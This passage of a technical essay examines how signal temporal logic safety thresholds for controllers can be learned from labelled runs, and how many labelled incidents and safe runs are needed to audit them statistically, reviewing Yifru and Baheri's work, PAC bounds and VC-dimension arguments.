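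Now suppose the real limit is 3.3 and the first fit gives 3.05. The controller stays below 3.05, the officer labels all 50 drives safe, and the loop stops after one round with a limit 0.25 too strict. Since no drive peaked between 3.05 and 3.3, the officer never had a chance to approve one. More rounds wouldn't help, because the next controller would train under the same limit.

A limit that is too lax can also survive if the controller stays below the real one. With a real limit of 3.1 and a fitted limit of 3.39, a sluggish controller that peaks at 2.9 also produces 50 safe drives. Something like this may have happened with Half Cheetah. The controllers trained under the learned limit were allowed to run faster than those trained under the true limit, but they earned about a fifth less reward per episode (an average of 2,114.7 against 2,676.1), so they were probably not running close to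 their limit.

The circle task also fits the pattern, since its strict error was about four times its lax error, but this is only one pair of numbers. The paper reports only one learned formula for each task, so readers can't tell how far the thresholds would move if someone ran the loop again.

Yifru and Baheri chose the share of safe runs as their stopping criterion because it reflects both the quality of the learned rule and how well the controller follows it. This is convenient for training, but an auditor can't separate the two afterwards. A batch with 47 safe runs might come from a correct rule and a controller that follows it, from a lax rule and a slow controller, or from a strict rule that the controller often breaks by a little. A failed batch is just as ambiguous, yet the loop always refits the thresholds after one, even if they were right and the problem was in the training.

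The stopping levels themselves came from the difficulty of the tasks. Yifru and Baheri lowered the level to 75% for the goal task because it had so many unknowns. This may be sensible for getting an algorithm to finish, but it has nothing to do with how much harm an incident does. At 75%, the loop can hand over a controller that had an incident in 12 of its last 50 runs. (Even 45 safe runs in 50 are weaker evidence than they look, as the arithmetic of the next section shows.)

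### Violations, and which rule they were counted against

The next table compares the three groups of controllers by their average number of violations per episode at the end of training, over three random seeds.

| Task | Trained with no limit | Trained under the true limit | Trained under the learned limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 390.3 | 1.41 | 8.39 |
| Goal | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
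| Half Cheetah | 957.6 | 1.67 | 0.62 |

Compared with having no limit, the learned limit removed about 98% of violations in the circle task and over 99.9% in the Half Cheetah task, but only half in the goal task. It also lowered reward. In the circle task, for instance, the average reward fell from 111.3 to 57.02. Controllers under the true limit earned about the same, 54.90, so most of that loss comes from having to obey a limit at all.

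The two figures in the Half Cheetah row may count different things, so they may not show that a guessed limit works better than the true one, as they seem to. During training, each controller is penalized for breaking its own rule, which is the true formula for one group and the learned formula for the other. Yifru and Baheri don't say which formula they used for the final averages. The figures accompany their training curves, so the learned formula seems more likely. But the controllers with no limit had no rule of their own, so their violations were presumably counted against the true limit.

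If the 0.62 counts violations of the learned limit, it leaves out every time step spent between 3.2096 and 3.3521, and the comparison with 1.67 makes the learned limit look better than it is. If it counts violations of the true limit, it is fairly good evidence that the learned limit's laxness did little harm with this particular controller. In the circle task, counting violations of the learned formula could instead overstate the danger, because the 8.39 would include time spent between −1.20 and −0.93, which was in fact safe. The 24.3 in the goal task is bad on either reading, because the controllers broke either the true rule or the learned one about 24 times an episode.

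Yifru and Baheri describe their results more favourably than their tables support. They write that their method reached zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks by the end of training, but the lowest of their three averages is 0.62. They also say its performance closely mirrors that of the controllers with the true limits, although those had about a sixth as many violations in the circle task and a fifth as many in the goal task. A smaller error is in a figure caption, which gives Half Cheetah two unknown parameters where its formula has one. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they acknowledge that the method needs a template and some labelled runs to begin with, that labelling demands a lot of experts, and that nothing guarantees a safe controller.

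All of these results also depend on the automated labeller, which never makes a mistake and applies a formula of exactly the template's form. The only remaining sources of error were the search, gaps in the labelled runs and imperfect training, so the thresholds above are closer to a best case than to what an officer should expect.

### The grid-world version of 2023

A year earlier, Yifru and Baheri (2023) had tried a more ambitious loop on much smaller problems in *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent had to reach a certain cell of a grid within a certain time. The algorithm was not given the cell, the deadline or a template. It used an evolutionary search to find formulas, dropping the worse half of the candidates in each generation and then mutating and recombining formulas to produce new ones. Since a deadline can't be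 checked from a single state, the controller received its reward only at the end of each episode. The reward was the episode's robustness under the current formula, plus 100 if that robustness was not negative.

This loop started from 1,000 labelled traces instead of 20. As in the later paper, a program supplied the labels.

| Grid | Unsafe runs in the first batch | Unsafe runs in the last batch | Misclassification rate of the formula |
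| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 10 × 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 6% |

The improvement from first batch to last is large in every row. But the share of runs still unsafe at the end grew about ninefold as the grid grew from 36 cells to 100, which is discouraging for a site as large as a works yard. A run counted as safe only if it also achieved its objective, so some of the runs counted as unsafe may only have been late.

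The 2023 paper also offers convergence theorems and an error bound. If they held up, they would be very useful for deciding how many labels are enough. The convergence argument concludes that the search finds the optimal formula if the controller is already optimal, and that training finds the optimal controller if the formula is already optimal. It does not show that a loop starting with a bad formula and a bad controller ever reaches a good version of either. The proof also defines a formula's fitness as a ratio of rewards, while the algorithm scores formulas mainly by how many traces they classify correctly.

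The error bound contains a term for human feedback,

$$C_3\, e^{-H},$$

where $H$ is the amount of feedback. If this were right, a modest number of labels would make the term vanish. But Yifru and Baheri assume the exponential decline and don't derive it, and they give neither a value for $C_3$ nor a unit for $H$. An auditor can't get a number of labels out of it.

### Later loops

Alternating between a rule and a controller also appears outside these two papers. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a field concerned with inferring limits from an expert's demonstrations, as repeatedly updating the constraints and then retraining the controller.

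*ILCL* applies this pattern to temporal logic. In each round, an evolutionary search looks for a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many runs as possible from the controllers trained so far. The next controller then trains under that formula. The method needs no template. It can handle rules about the past because it adds a record of progress through the formula to the controller's state and spreads the penalty for a violation over individual time steps. In four simulated tasks, it had the lowest violation scores of the methods compared, with rewards close to the experts'. It also transferred to a real robot that had to push a peg into a shallow hole.

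Without labels, however, the learned limit can be stricter than an expert would require. *ILCL* scores a candidate formula higher for rejecting any run by an earlier controller, whether or not an expert would have objected to that run. Suppose the demonstrations all stay below 3.0 and an earlier controller drove at 3.05. The search will favour a limit between the two, even if the officer would have accepted 3.3. In Yifru and Baheri's loop, the officer can label the drive at 3.05 safe, and the limit then has to rise.

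Other recent work uses the expert's verdicts without the template. Low and colleagues, for example, train an estimator on whole-run labels and use its output as the cost during training. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) questions a different assumption, that someone can separate safety from the task beforehand. Many methods need either a known task reward or separate preference labels for each objective. Yifru and Baheri's loop also relies on this separation, since the reward is given and only the limit is unknown. If an officer marked a drive unsafe partly because it was late, the assumption would fail and the error would carry into the fitted speed limit.

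None of these later methods uses safe and unsafe labels to fill in the blanks of a fixed template, so they don't show how well Yifru and Baheri's loop would work with a person doing the labelling.

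## How many labelled incidents test a finished specification?

An auditor can test a finished specification without knowing how its thresholds were found. They freeze the specification, collect incidents that weren't used to choose it, and count how many it wrongly accepts. If it accepts none, a short calculation gives an upper limit on its miss rate. Most of the difficulty is in collecting incidents that meet the calculation's conditions.

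### The zero-miss rule

Suppose the specification's true miss rate is $p$. It then catches (that is, rejects) a randomly chosen fresh incident with probability $1-p$, and it catches $m$ independent ones with probability $(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is above ε, this probability is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The auditor therefore chooses $m$ so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

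A specification that misses more than ε of incidents then has less than a δ chance of catching all $m$. With ε and δ both at 5%, the test needs 59 incidents, because $0.95^{58}$ is 5.1% and $0.95^{59}$ is 4.8%. The table gives the number of incidents needed for 95% confidence, including for a version of the test that allows one miss.

| Largest miss rate (ε) | Incidents needed, no misses | Incidents needed, one miss allowed | Runs needed for the no-miss test at one incident per 1,000 |
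| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | about 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | about 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 3 million |

At 95% confidence, the no-miss number is roughly 3/ε, so verifying a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many incidents. Raising the confidence level requires a smaller increase. At an ε of 5%, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number from 59 to 90.

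The number of thresholds doesn't appear in the formula. Testing a rule with 16 fitted coordinates takes the same 59 incidents as testing a single speed limit, because the auditor is testing one frozen rule, not the search that produced it.

Even a specification with a true miss rate of 1% catches all 59 incidents only 55% of the time. Using 93 incidents and allowing one miss raises its chance of passing to 76%, while a specification that misses 5% still passes at most 5% of the time. An auditor who expects the specification to be good but imperfect may therefore prefer the larger test, but has to choose it before seeing any results.

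Some safety engineers use a Bayesian version. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) first assumes that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, it updates that assumption to a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. After 59 incidents and no misses, the mean is 1/61, or 1.6%, and 95% of the distribution lies below 4.9%. The two approaches nearly agree here, although the Bayesian result is a probability for the miss rate itself and depends on the starting assumption.

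### When there are misses, and how to test for false alarms

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, covers any number of misses. For $k$ misses among $m$ incidents, its upper end is the miss rate $p_U$ at which so few misses would be a surprise, and its lower end is the rate $p_L$ at which so many would be:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{m-i} = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{m} \binom{m}{i} p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{m-i} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

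If there are no misses, $p_L$ is zero. An auditor who cares only about the upper end can put all of δ there, which for $k = 0$ gives the zero-miss rule again. Statistical software often reports the two-sided interval by default. For 59 incidents and no misses, the upper end of that interval is 6.1%, compared with 5% for the one-sided bound.

Small samples give wide intervals. The first section compared two rules on 1,000 drives. The first rule missed 1 of the 10 incidents and rejected 50 of the 990 safe drives, while the second missed 5 incidents and rejected 10 safe drives. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.3% to 45% for the first rule and 19% to 81% for the second. The interval for the first rule's false alarm rate is much narrower, 3.8% to 6.6%, because there were so many safe drives.

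To bound the false alarm rate, the auditor applies the same formulas to fresh safe runs. If the specification accepts 59 out of 59, its false alarm rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. Safe runs are usually plentiful, so this half of the test takes little effort. To make both claims together with 95% confidence, the auditor can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises each sample from 59 to 72.

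Unnecessary interventions and missed interventions need separate records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs showing that a classifier failed, but not how, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle's safety monitor decides 50,000 times whether to allow a manoeuvre or intervene. It intervenes twice when it shouldn't and fails to intervene twice when it should, so missed interventions are 0.004% of all decisions. But if only 20 decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 2 of those 20, or 10%, with an interval from about 1% to 32%.

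### What 59 incidents cost

If one run in 1,000 is an incident, collecting 59 incidents takes about 59,000 runs on average. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of collecting all 59 would need to plan for about 72,000 runs, because the number of incidents in a given number of runs varies. If the safety officer spent two minutes on each replay, labelling 59,000 runs would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

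Showing the officer only the drives that the specification rejects would save that time but hide every missed incident, because a missed incident is by definition a drive that the specification accepts. The measured miss rate would then be zero however bad the specification was.

A specification that already controls the vehicle is also harder to test because, as Salako and Muhammad explain, an intervention can change the future that would have shown whether it was necessary. If the yard vehicle brakes whenever the learned rule is about to be violated, the incidents that the rule catches never happen, and only the missed ones remain in the log. The auditor could run the rule in the background without letting it act, or reconstruct what would have happened, which requires a model of how the vehicle and everyone around it would have behaved.

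Staging incidents is much easier. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example of 1,000 test-track runs that re-enact an encounter rare in traffic, with the details of each run drawn at random from a learned distribution. Staging 59 incidents is a small job by comparison. However, the result applies to the operating distribution only if the staged incidents have the same mix as real ones.

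Suppose a tenth of the yard's incidents happen at the gate, where the specification catches 80% of them, and it catches every incident elsewhere. It then misses 2% of incidents in operation. A test with half its incidents at the gate would put the miss rate at about 10%, and a test with none there would put it at zero. The auditor can correct for this by testing each kind of incident separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is in operation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make the same point about testing whole vehicles. They argue that scenario tests can support a reliability estimate if the tester explicitly accounts for how often scenarios occur, but that covering many scenarios does not by itself show how much risk remains.

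### The controller's own failure rate is a different quantity

In the zero-miss test, each trial is an incident, and the outcome is whether the specification rejects it. In the older literature on testing safety-critical software, a trial is an hour of operation or a mile of driving, and the outcome is whether the system fails. The arithmetic is the same, but the failure rates of interest are so low that the amount of testing required is impractically large.

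Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed $10^{-9}$. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. To establish the rate with 95% confidence, the copies would have to run about three times as long without any failure.

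Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

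Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad cite Kalra and Paddock's argument, based on classical statistics, that road testing alone cannot feasibly show that the cars are reliable. If the acceptable rate were one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues say that road testing generally requires millions or billions of miles, and that the industry has largely turned to scenario tests instead.

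A specification test can be much smaller because it starts from incidents, and because an auditor may settle for a miss rate of 5% or 1%. But it doesn't measure how often the controller has incidents, which takes a separate count over ordinary runs. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of runs that are incidents the specification misses. If one drive in 1,000 is an incident and the specification misses 5% of incidents, it accepts an incident in one drive in 20,000.

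Testing for that combined rate directly takes practically the same number of drives as before. To show with 95% confidence that accepted incidents occur at most once in 20,000 drives, the auditor needs about 59,900 drives without an accepted incident. A weaker combined target would take fewer drives, but a useless specification could meet it. For example, if incidents of any kind occurred once in 1,000 drives, a specification that accepted everything would meet a target of one accepted incident in 500 drives.

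### Incidents that helped to choose the specification

The zero-miss rule requires the specification to be fixed before the incidents are drawn. Otherwise the fitting algorithm may have selected the specification because it catches those incidents. In the extreme case, a formula that describes each of the 59 recorded incidents in detail and rejects nothing else would catch all 59 but miss nearly every new one.

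Choosing among ordinary rules has a similar effect. Suppose an algorithm tries 100 candidates that each miss 5% of incidents, and their mistakes are independent. Each has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 incidents, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The algorithm picks that one, but its perfect record is almost no evidence about its miss rate. A person who looks at the test incidents and then changes the template also reuses data.

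(Candidates from the same template make related mistakes, so the damage can be smaller. Guarantees that allow for the fitting do exist, and they are the subject of the next section.)

### Testing until something passes

Yifru and Baheri's loop, described in the previous section, stops at the first batch with at least 45 safe runs out of 50. Taken alone, a batch with 45 safe runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97% for the share of the controller's runs that are safe. A controller that is safe in only 80% of runs has a 4.8% chance of reaching 45 safe runs in one batch.

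But the loop gives many controllers a chance. If nine successive controllers were each only 80% safe, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^9 \approx 36\%.$$

The circle task took nine rounds on average. Its controllers probably improved over those rounds, so 36% is not an estimate of how often that experiment stopped by luck. Repeated testing still makes the final batch weaker evidence than the same 45 safe runs from a single planned test. Freezing the last controller and labelling a fresh batch would remove this problem with only 50 more labels.

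Repeated testing weakens the zero-miss rule in the same way. If a developer submits nine different specifications that each miss 5% of incidents, and the auditor tests each on 59 fresh ones, the chance that one of them passes is again 36%. An auditor who knows there will be nine attempts can divide the 5% among them, which raises the requirement to 102 incidents per attempt. If the number of attempts is open-ended, the auditor can allow the $i$-th attempt a failure probability of

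$$\frac{\delta}{i(i+1)},$$

because these add up to δ however long the series runs. The first attempt then needs 72 incidents, the second 94 and the ninth 147.

Extending a failed test is a less obvious kind of repetition. Suppose the auditor plans for 59 incidents with no misses, sees one miss, and continues to 93, where the table allows one. Either test alone would pass a specification that misses 5% of incidents at most 5% of the time, but the combined procedure passes it 7.5% of the time.

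*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, cites two earlier works on the problem, *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* and Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. A test like Wald's lets the auditor check the results after every incident. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 for each incident caught and by 0.01/0.05 for each miss. The score measures how much more likely the results are under a miss rate of 1% than under one of 5%. If the true miss rate is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore accept the specification as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 73 incidents with no misses and about 39 more for each miss. With no misses, this is 14 more incidents than the fixed test needs, because the sequential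 test lets the auditor keep going.

### Incidents that come in clusters

The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but real incidents tend to occur in clusters. If the vehicle kept running too fast down the same slope one afternoon, ten incidents from that afternoon may all peak near 4.4 metres per second. A limit of 3.39 catches all ten for the same reason, and they provide no evidence about an incident that peaks at 3.2.

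A standard correction divides the number of incidents by a factor that grows with the size of the clusters:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of incidents in each event and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within an event. If ρ is 0, catching one incident gives no information about the others, and if ρ is 1, the specification catches either all the incidents in an event or none of them. For 60 incidents from 6 events of 10, with ρ at 0.5, the effective number is $60/5.5$, or about 11. The zero-miss rule gives a miss rate of up to 24% for 11 incidents, compared with just under 5% for 60 independent incidents. To match 59 independent incidents, the auditor would need about 325 from events with the same $n$ and ρ.

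The correction is only a rough guide when there are few events, and ρ is hard to estimate. If the specification caught every incident, all the outcomes are identical and can't show whether misses would have clustered, so the auditor has to assume a value for ρ or take one from elsewhere. Counting each event as a single incident avoids the assumption and would put the upper limit for 6 events at 39%.

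Logs from continuous operation are especially prone to dependence between decisions. Salako and Muhammad say that the assumption of independent, identically distributed decisions is "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions may be linked. In their made-up sample log, the vehicle's speed stays between 14.5 and 15.1 metres per second for six decisions in a row. They recommend recalculating a claim under different degrees of dependence to check whether it still holds.

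### Could an expert read the formula instead?

The auditor might avoid much of this work if a person could judge a specification by reading it. The most direct evidence against relying on that is a study by Siu and colleagues, in which people judged STL rules correctly 45% of the time. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases. Each case paired a capture-the-flag map with a specification for one team's plans, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. The three possible answers were valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, and invalid because some permitted plan would lose, so random guessing would score about 33%.

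The third answer matters most to a safety auditor because it means the rule permits a bad outcome. Participants got most of those cases wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there, when they should have considered every plan the rule permits.

Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right. The team also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

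A follow-up by Hurley, Siu and colleagues (2024), *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, had 55 people judge specifications. Some had to draw three winning trajectories before approving a specification, or one losing trajectory before rejecting it. Accuracy was 65% overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and drawing examples made no significant difference, with or without feedback. The follow-up offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the higher accuracy than in the earlier study isn't evidence of progress.

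These were grid games with unfamiliar rules, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to real robots. Reading a short formula can still expose an obvious mistake, such as "eventually" in place of "always", or a limit in kilometres per hour that should be in metres per second. But, as the first section noted, reading the formula cannot show whether a plausible limit is the right one.

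### What recent statistical guarantees certify

Several recent methods combine temporal logic with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, in which "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to $1-\delta$. The methods differ in which two things they compare.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, come closest to the auditor's test. Their learner finds a formula by asking a teacher to label traces, which here are sequences of true-or-false events instead of measured speeds. It then freezes the formula and asks for labels on $P$ fresh traces. If all of them agree with the formula, the overall error rate is at most

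$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For 60 traces and a δ of 5%, that is just under 5%. This is the zero-miss rule in a slightly simplified form, applied to all traces and not only to incidents, so it puts no useful limit on the miss rate when incidents are rare.

In the experiments, the teacher was a program that knew the right formula. When traces could contain any sequence of events, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated environments where only some sequences are possible, such as a taxi task and a grid with a locked door, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The guarantee still held, because the undetected formulas had an estimated error of at most 0.2% on the random behaviour used for testing. But they were still wrong about some possible behaviour, which a different controller might produce often.

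Other methods check whether the controller obeys a given rule. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 simulated runs to build a tube of states that should contain most future trajectories, and another 1,500 to measure how often trajectories leave it. It then calculates the lowest and highest robustness possible inside the tube. For a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within certain limits on height and motion, these bounds were 0.035 and 0.1305. At least 90.88% of new runs are guaranteed to fall in that range, with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$. Since the whole range is positive, at least that share of runs satisfies the specification. For a vessel in a collision-avoidance task, the tube contained at least 95.88% of trajectories.

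The estimate is cautious, since all 150,000 further quadrotor runs had a robustness inside the range. Measuring robustness directly on the runs gave a narrower range and a better guarantee of 97.78%, but took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, mostly to generate the samples. pacSTL can also reuse the tube to evaluate a new formula without more runs, for example if an engineer changes the height limit.

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a system with a limited number of states and inputs is to stay safe for a set number of steps. The method assumes that every input sequence is equally likely and that anyone can observe whether a run was safe. For a coffee machine with four possible inputs at each of five steps, 1,000 samples gave a safety probability of 27% with only 45% confidence.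 By the paper's formula, 95% confidence would take about 11,000 samples. The machine has only 1,024 possible input sequences, so trying each one once would give the exact answer with less work.

Neither of these last two methods tests whether the rule matches an expert's judgement. Plambeck and colleagues take the safe or unsafe outcome as observable. Krasowski and colleagues take the formula as given and assume that runs are independent and that conditions don't change between testing and use. If a learned limit is too lax, pacSTL can still certify that nearly all runs satisfy it, and more runs would only strengthen the certificate.

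## How many labelled trajectories does it take to learn the thresholds?

Suppose the officer's rule has the template's form, every label is correct, and the labelled drives are independent draws from the operating distribution. Then 59 incidents are enough both to choose a single speed limit and to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 5% of incidents. Learning several limits at once takes many more labels, and the safe drives provide most of the information.

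### One limit, set from the safe drives

The officer's real limit is $c^*$, and the learned limit $c$ is the highest peak speed among $n$ labelled safe drives. This is the lowest limit consistent with the labels. It can't cause a miss, because $c \leq c^*$ and every incident peaks above $c^*$. That holds however few safe drives there are, with or without recorded incidents.

Too few safe drives lead to false alarms instead, on safe drives that peak between $c$ and $c^*$. To bound their share, imagine lining up all the safe drives the vehicle could produce by peak speed, and marking off the fastest 5%. If even one of the $n$ labelled drives comes from that group, $c$ is at least as high as the bottom of the group, and at most 5% of safe drives can peak above it. The chance that none of them comes from the group is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. For any tolerance,

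$$P(\text{false alarm rate} > \varepsilon) \leq (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

### One limit, set from the incidents

The opposite choice is to require the speed to stay below the peak of the slowest of $m$ labelled incidents. Safe drives all peak at or below $c^*$ and incidents all peak above it, so this rule raises no false alarms. It misses only incidents that are slower than the slowest on record. Now mark off the slowest 5% of all possible incidents. If one of the $m$ labelled incidents comes from that group, the rule misses at most 5%, so

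$$P(\text{miss rate} > \varepsilon) \leq (1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

and 59 incidents are again enough. The three incidents of the slower yard vehicle, with a limit just under 3.4, would only bound the miss rate at 63%.

Reusing the incidents is valid here, although it would invalidate the zero-miss test of a finished specification. The proof already accounts for choosing the threshold from the same incidents, because the rule has a high miss rate only if all 59 incidents happened to fall outside the slowest 5%.

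The bound on misses holds even if the template is wrong, because it relies only on the limit being the lowest of the 59 incident speeds. If the officer also objects to sharp turns at low speed, some incidents will be slow, so the limit will drop to match them and the error will appear as false alarms. But the zero miss rate of the limit set from safe drives follows entirely from the assumption that speed is all that matters, which can't be checked without recorded incidents.

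Nuclear engineers have long used the same calculation under the name Wilks's formula, which dates from 1941. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) applies it to sampling waste. After 59 measurements, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the waste is at or below the highest value measured. Raising both figures to 99% takes 459 measurements.

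*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that such limits are not repeatable, since a second batch of equal size gives a higher maximum half the time. Another 59 incidents from the yard would be as likely to give a higher speed limit as a lower one. This is a good reason not to treat the learned limit $c$ as a measurement of $c^*$. The guarantee concerns the share of incidents that the rule misses, which can be small even when $c$ is far from $c^*$, provided few incidents peak between the two.

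An auditor who wants a limit between the two extremes can combine the bounds. No consistent limit misses more incidents than the highest one or raises more false alarms than the lowest. With 72 safe drives and 72 incidents, both error rates are therefore at most 5%, with 95% confidence overall, for any consistent limit an optimiser returns.

### Several upper limits

Suppose the vehicle can also tip over, and the template has two upper limits that must both hold, one on speed and one on tilt. In general there are $k$ limits. Each learned limit is the highest value in any labelled safe drive. No learned limit is above the real one, so the rule still misses no unsafe drive. It raises a false alarm on any safe drive that exceeds at least one learned limit.

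Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a proof that carries over. Their example is to learn what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of men whom someone has classified, by drawing the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. A rectangle has four sides to learn. For $k$ upper limits, the argument runs as follows:

1. For each limit, mark off the share $\varepsilon/k$ of safe drives with the highest values of that quantity.
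2. If the labelled safe drives include at least one from each of the $k$ groups, false alarms can come only from those groups, and their share is at most $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$.
3. The chance that the $n$ labelled drives include none from a particular group is at most $(1-\varepsilon/k)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/k}$.
4. The chance that at least one group has no labelled drive is therefore at most $k\,e^{-n\varepsilon/k}$.

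Requiring this last quantity to be at most δ gives

$$n \geq \frac{k}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{k}{\delta}.$$

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 300 safe drives for one limit (299 by the exact calculation), 738 for two and 9,230 for sixteen. At two minutes per replay, 9,230 drives would take the officer just over 300 hours.

These numbers are sufficient, but they don't predict how many drives a particular yard will need. A drive that is both fast and steeply tilted belongs to two groups, so step 2 counts it twice. Step 4 adds up the chances of $k$ gaps in the data as if no two could occur together.

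A different argument gives a better idea of the typical result. Take $n+1$ safe drives and choose one at random to be the new one. It causes a false alarm only if it alone has the highest value of some quantity, which can be true of at most $k$ drives. The average false alarm rate is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For sixteen limits, 1,599 safe drives bring this average down to 1%, compared with the 9,230 above. A bound on the average is weaker than a 95% guarantee, but most of the difference arises because the proof behind the 9,230 figure overestimates how many drives are needed.

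The scenario approach removes much of that slack. It covers optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that a substantial part of data-driven verification relies on it. Its basic bound depends on the number of values being optimised, which is one in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021). Here it is $k$, because the problem is to make each of $k$ limits as low as the safe drives allow. The condition becomes

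$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \leq \delta,$$

which takes 473 safe drives for two limits and about 2,300 for sixteen. The 473 also appeared in the previous section, as the number of incidents for a test that allows one miss, because the two formulas are the same.

### What an incident rules out

If the specification has only a speed limit, an incident that peaked at 3.4 metres per second proves that the real limit is below 3.4. If there is also a tilt limit, an incident that peaked at 3.4 metres per second and 12 degrees of tilt proves only that the speed limit is below 3.4 or the tilt limit is below 12. A safe drive with the same peaks would prove that both limits are at least that high.

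Suppose the safe drives on record reached speeds of up to 3.0 metres per second and tilts of up to 8 degrees. The rules "speed below 3.4 metres per second, any tilt" and "tilt below 12 degrees, any speed" then both agree with every label. The first would fail to flag a slow drive that tips over, and the second would fail to flag a fast drive on level ground. Since neither rule is laxer than the other, the proof for 59 incidents no longer applies.

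Some incidents show which limit they crossed. If an incident peaked at a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a tilt of only 5 degrees, tilt can't be the reason, because the officer has already accepted 8 degrees. With $k$ limits, this works only if the other $k-1$ values all fall within ranges the officer has already accepted. If each does so independently with a probability of 80%, an incident shows which limit it crossed 80% of the time with two limits, but only 3.5% of the time with sixteen.

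As $k$ grows, the safe drives set the strict limits directly and narrow down what each incident could mean.

### VC dimension and the general bounds

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a template by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of drives that the template can sort in every possible way as its thresholds vary. For example, if two drives have peak speeds of 3 and 4, a speed limit can accept both, neither, or only the slower one, but never only the faster one. A speed limit can sort one drive in every way but not two, so its VC dimension is 1.

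With limits on speed and tilt, each drive can be plotted as a point, with speed on the horizontal axis and tilt on the vertical. Each pair of limits accepts everything below and to the left of a corner. Moving the corner can produce all four labellings of a fast, level drive and a slow, tilted one. Among any three drives, at least one is neither the fastest nor the most tilted, so any corner that accepts the other two also accepts it. The VC dimension is therefore 2, and the same reasoning gives $k$ for $k$ upper limits. A range with both a lower and an upper limit also has a VC dimension of 2.

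Blumer and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is $d$, any consistent rule has an error rate of at most ε with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that the number of labels is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

They also give a simpler bound for a finite number $N$ of candidate rules. A candidate with an error rate above ε fits $n$ labels with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance that any such candidate fits is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^n$. It is therefore enough to have

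$$n \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

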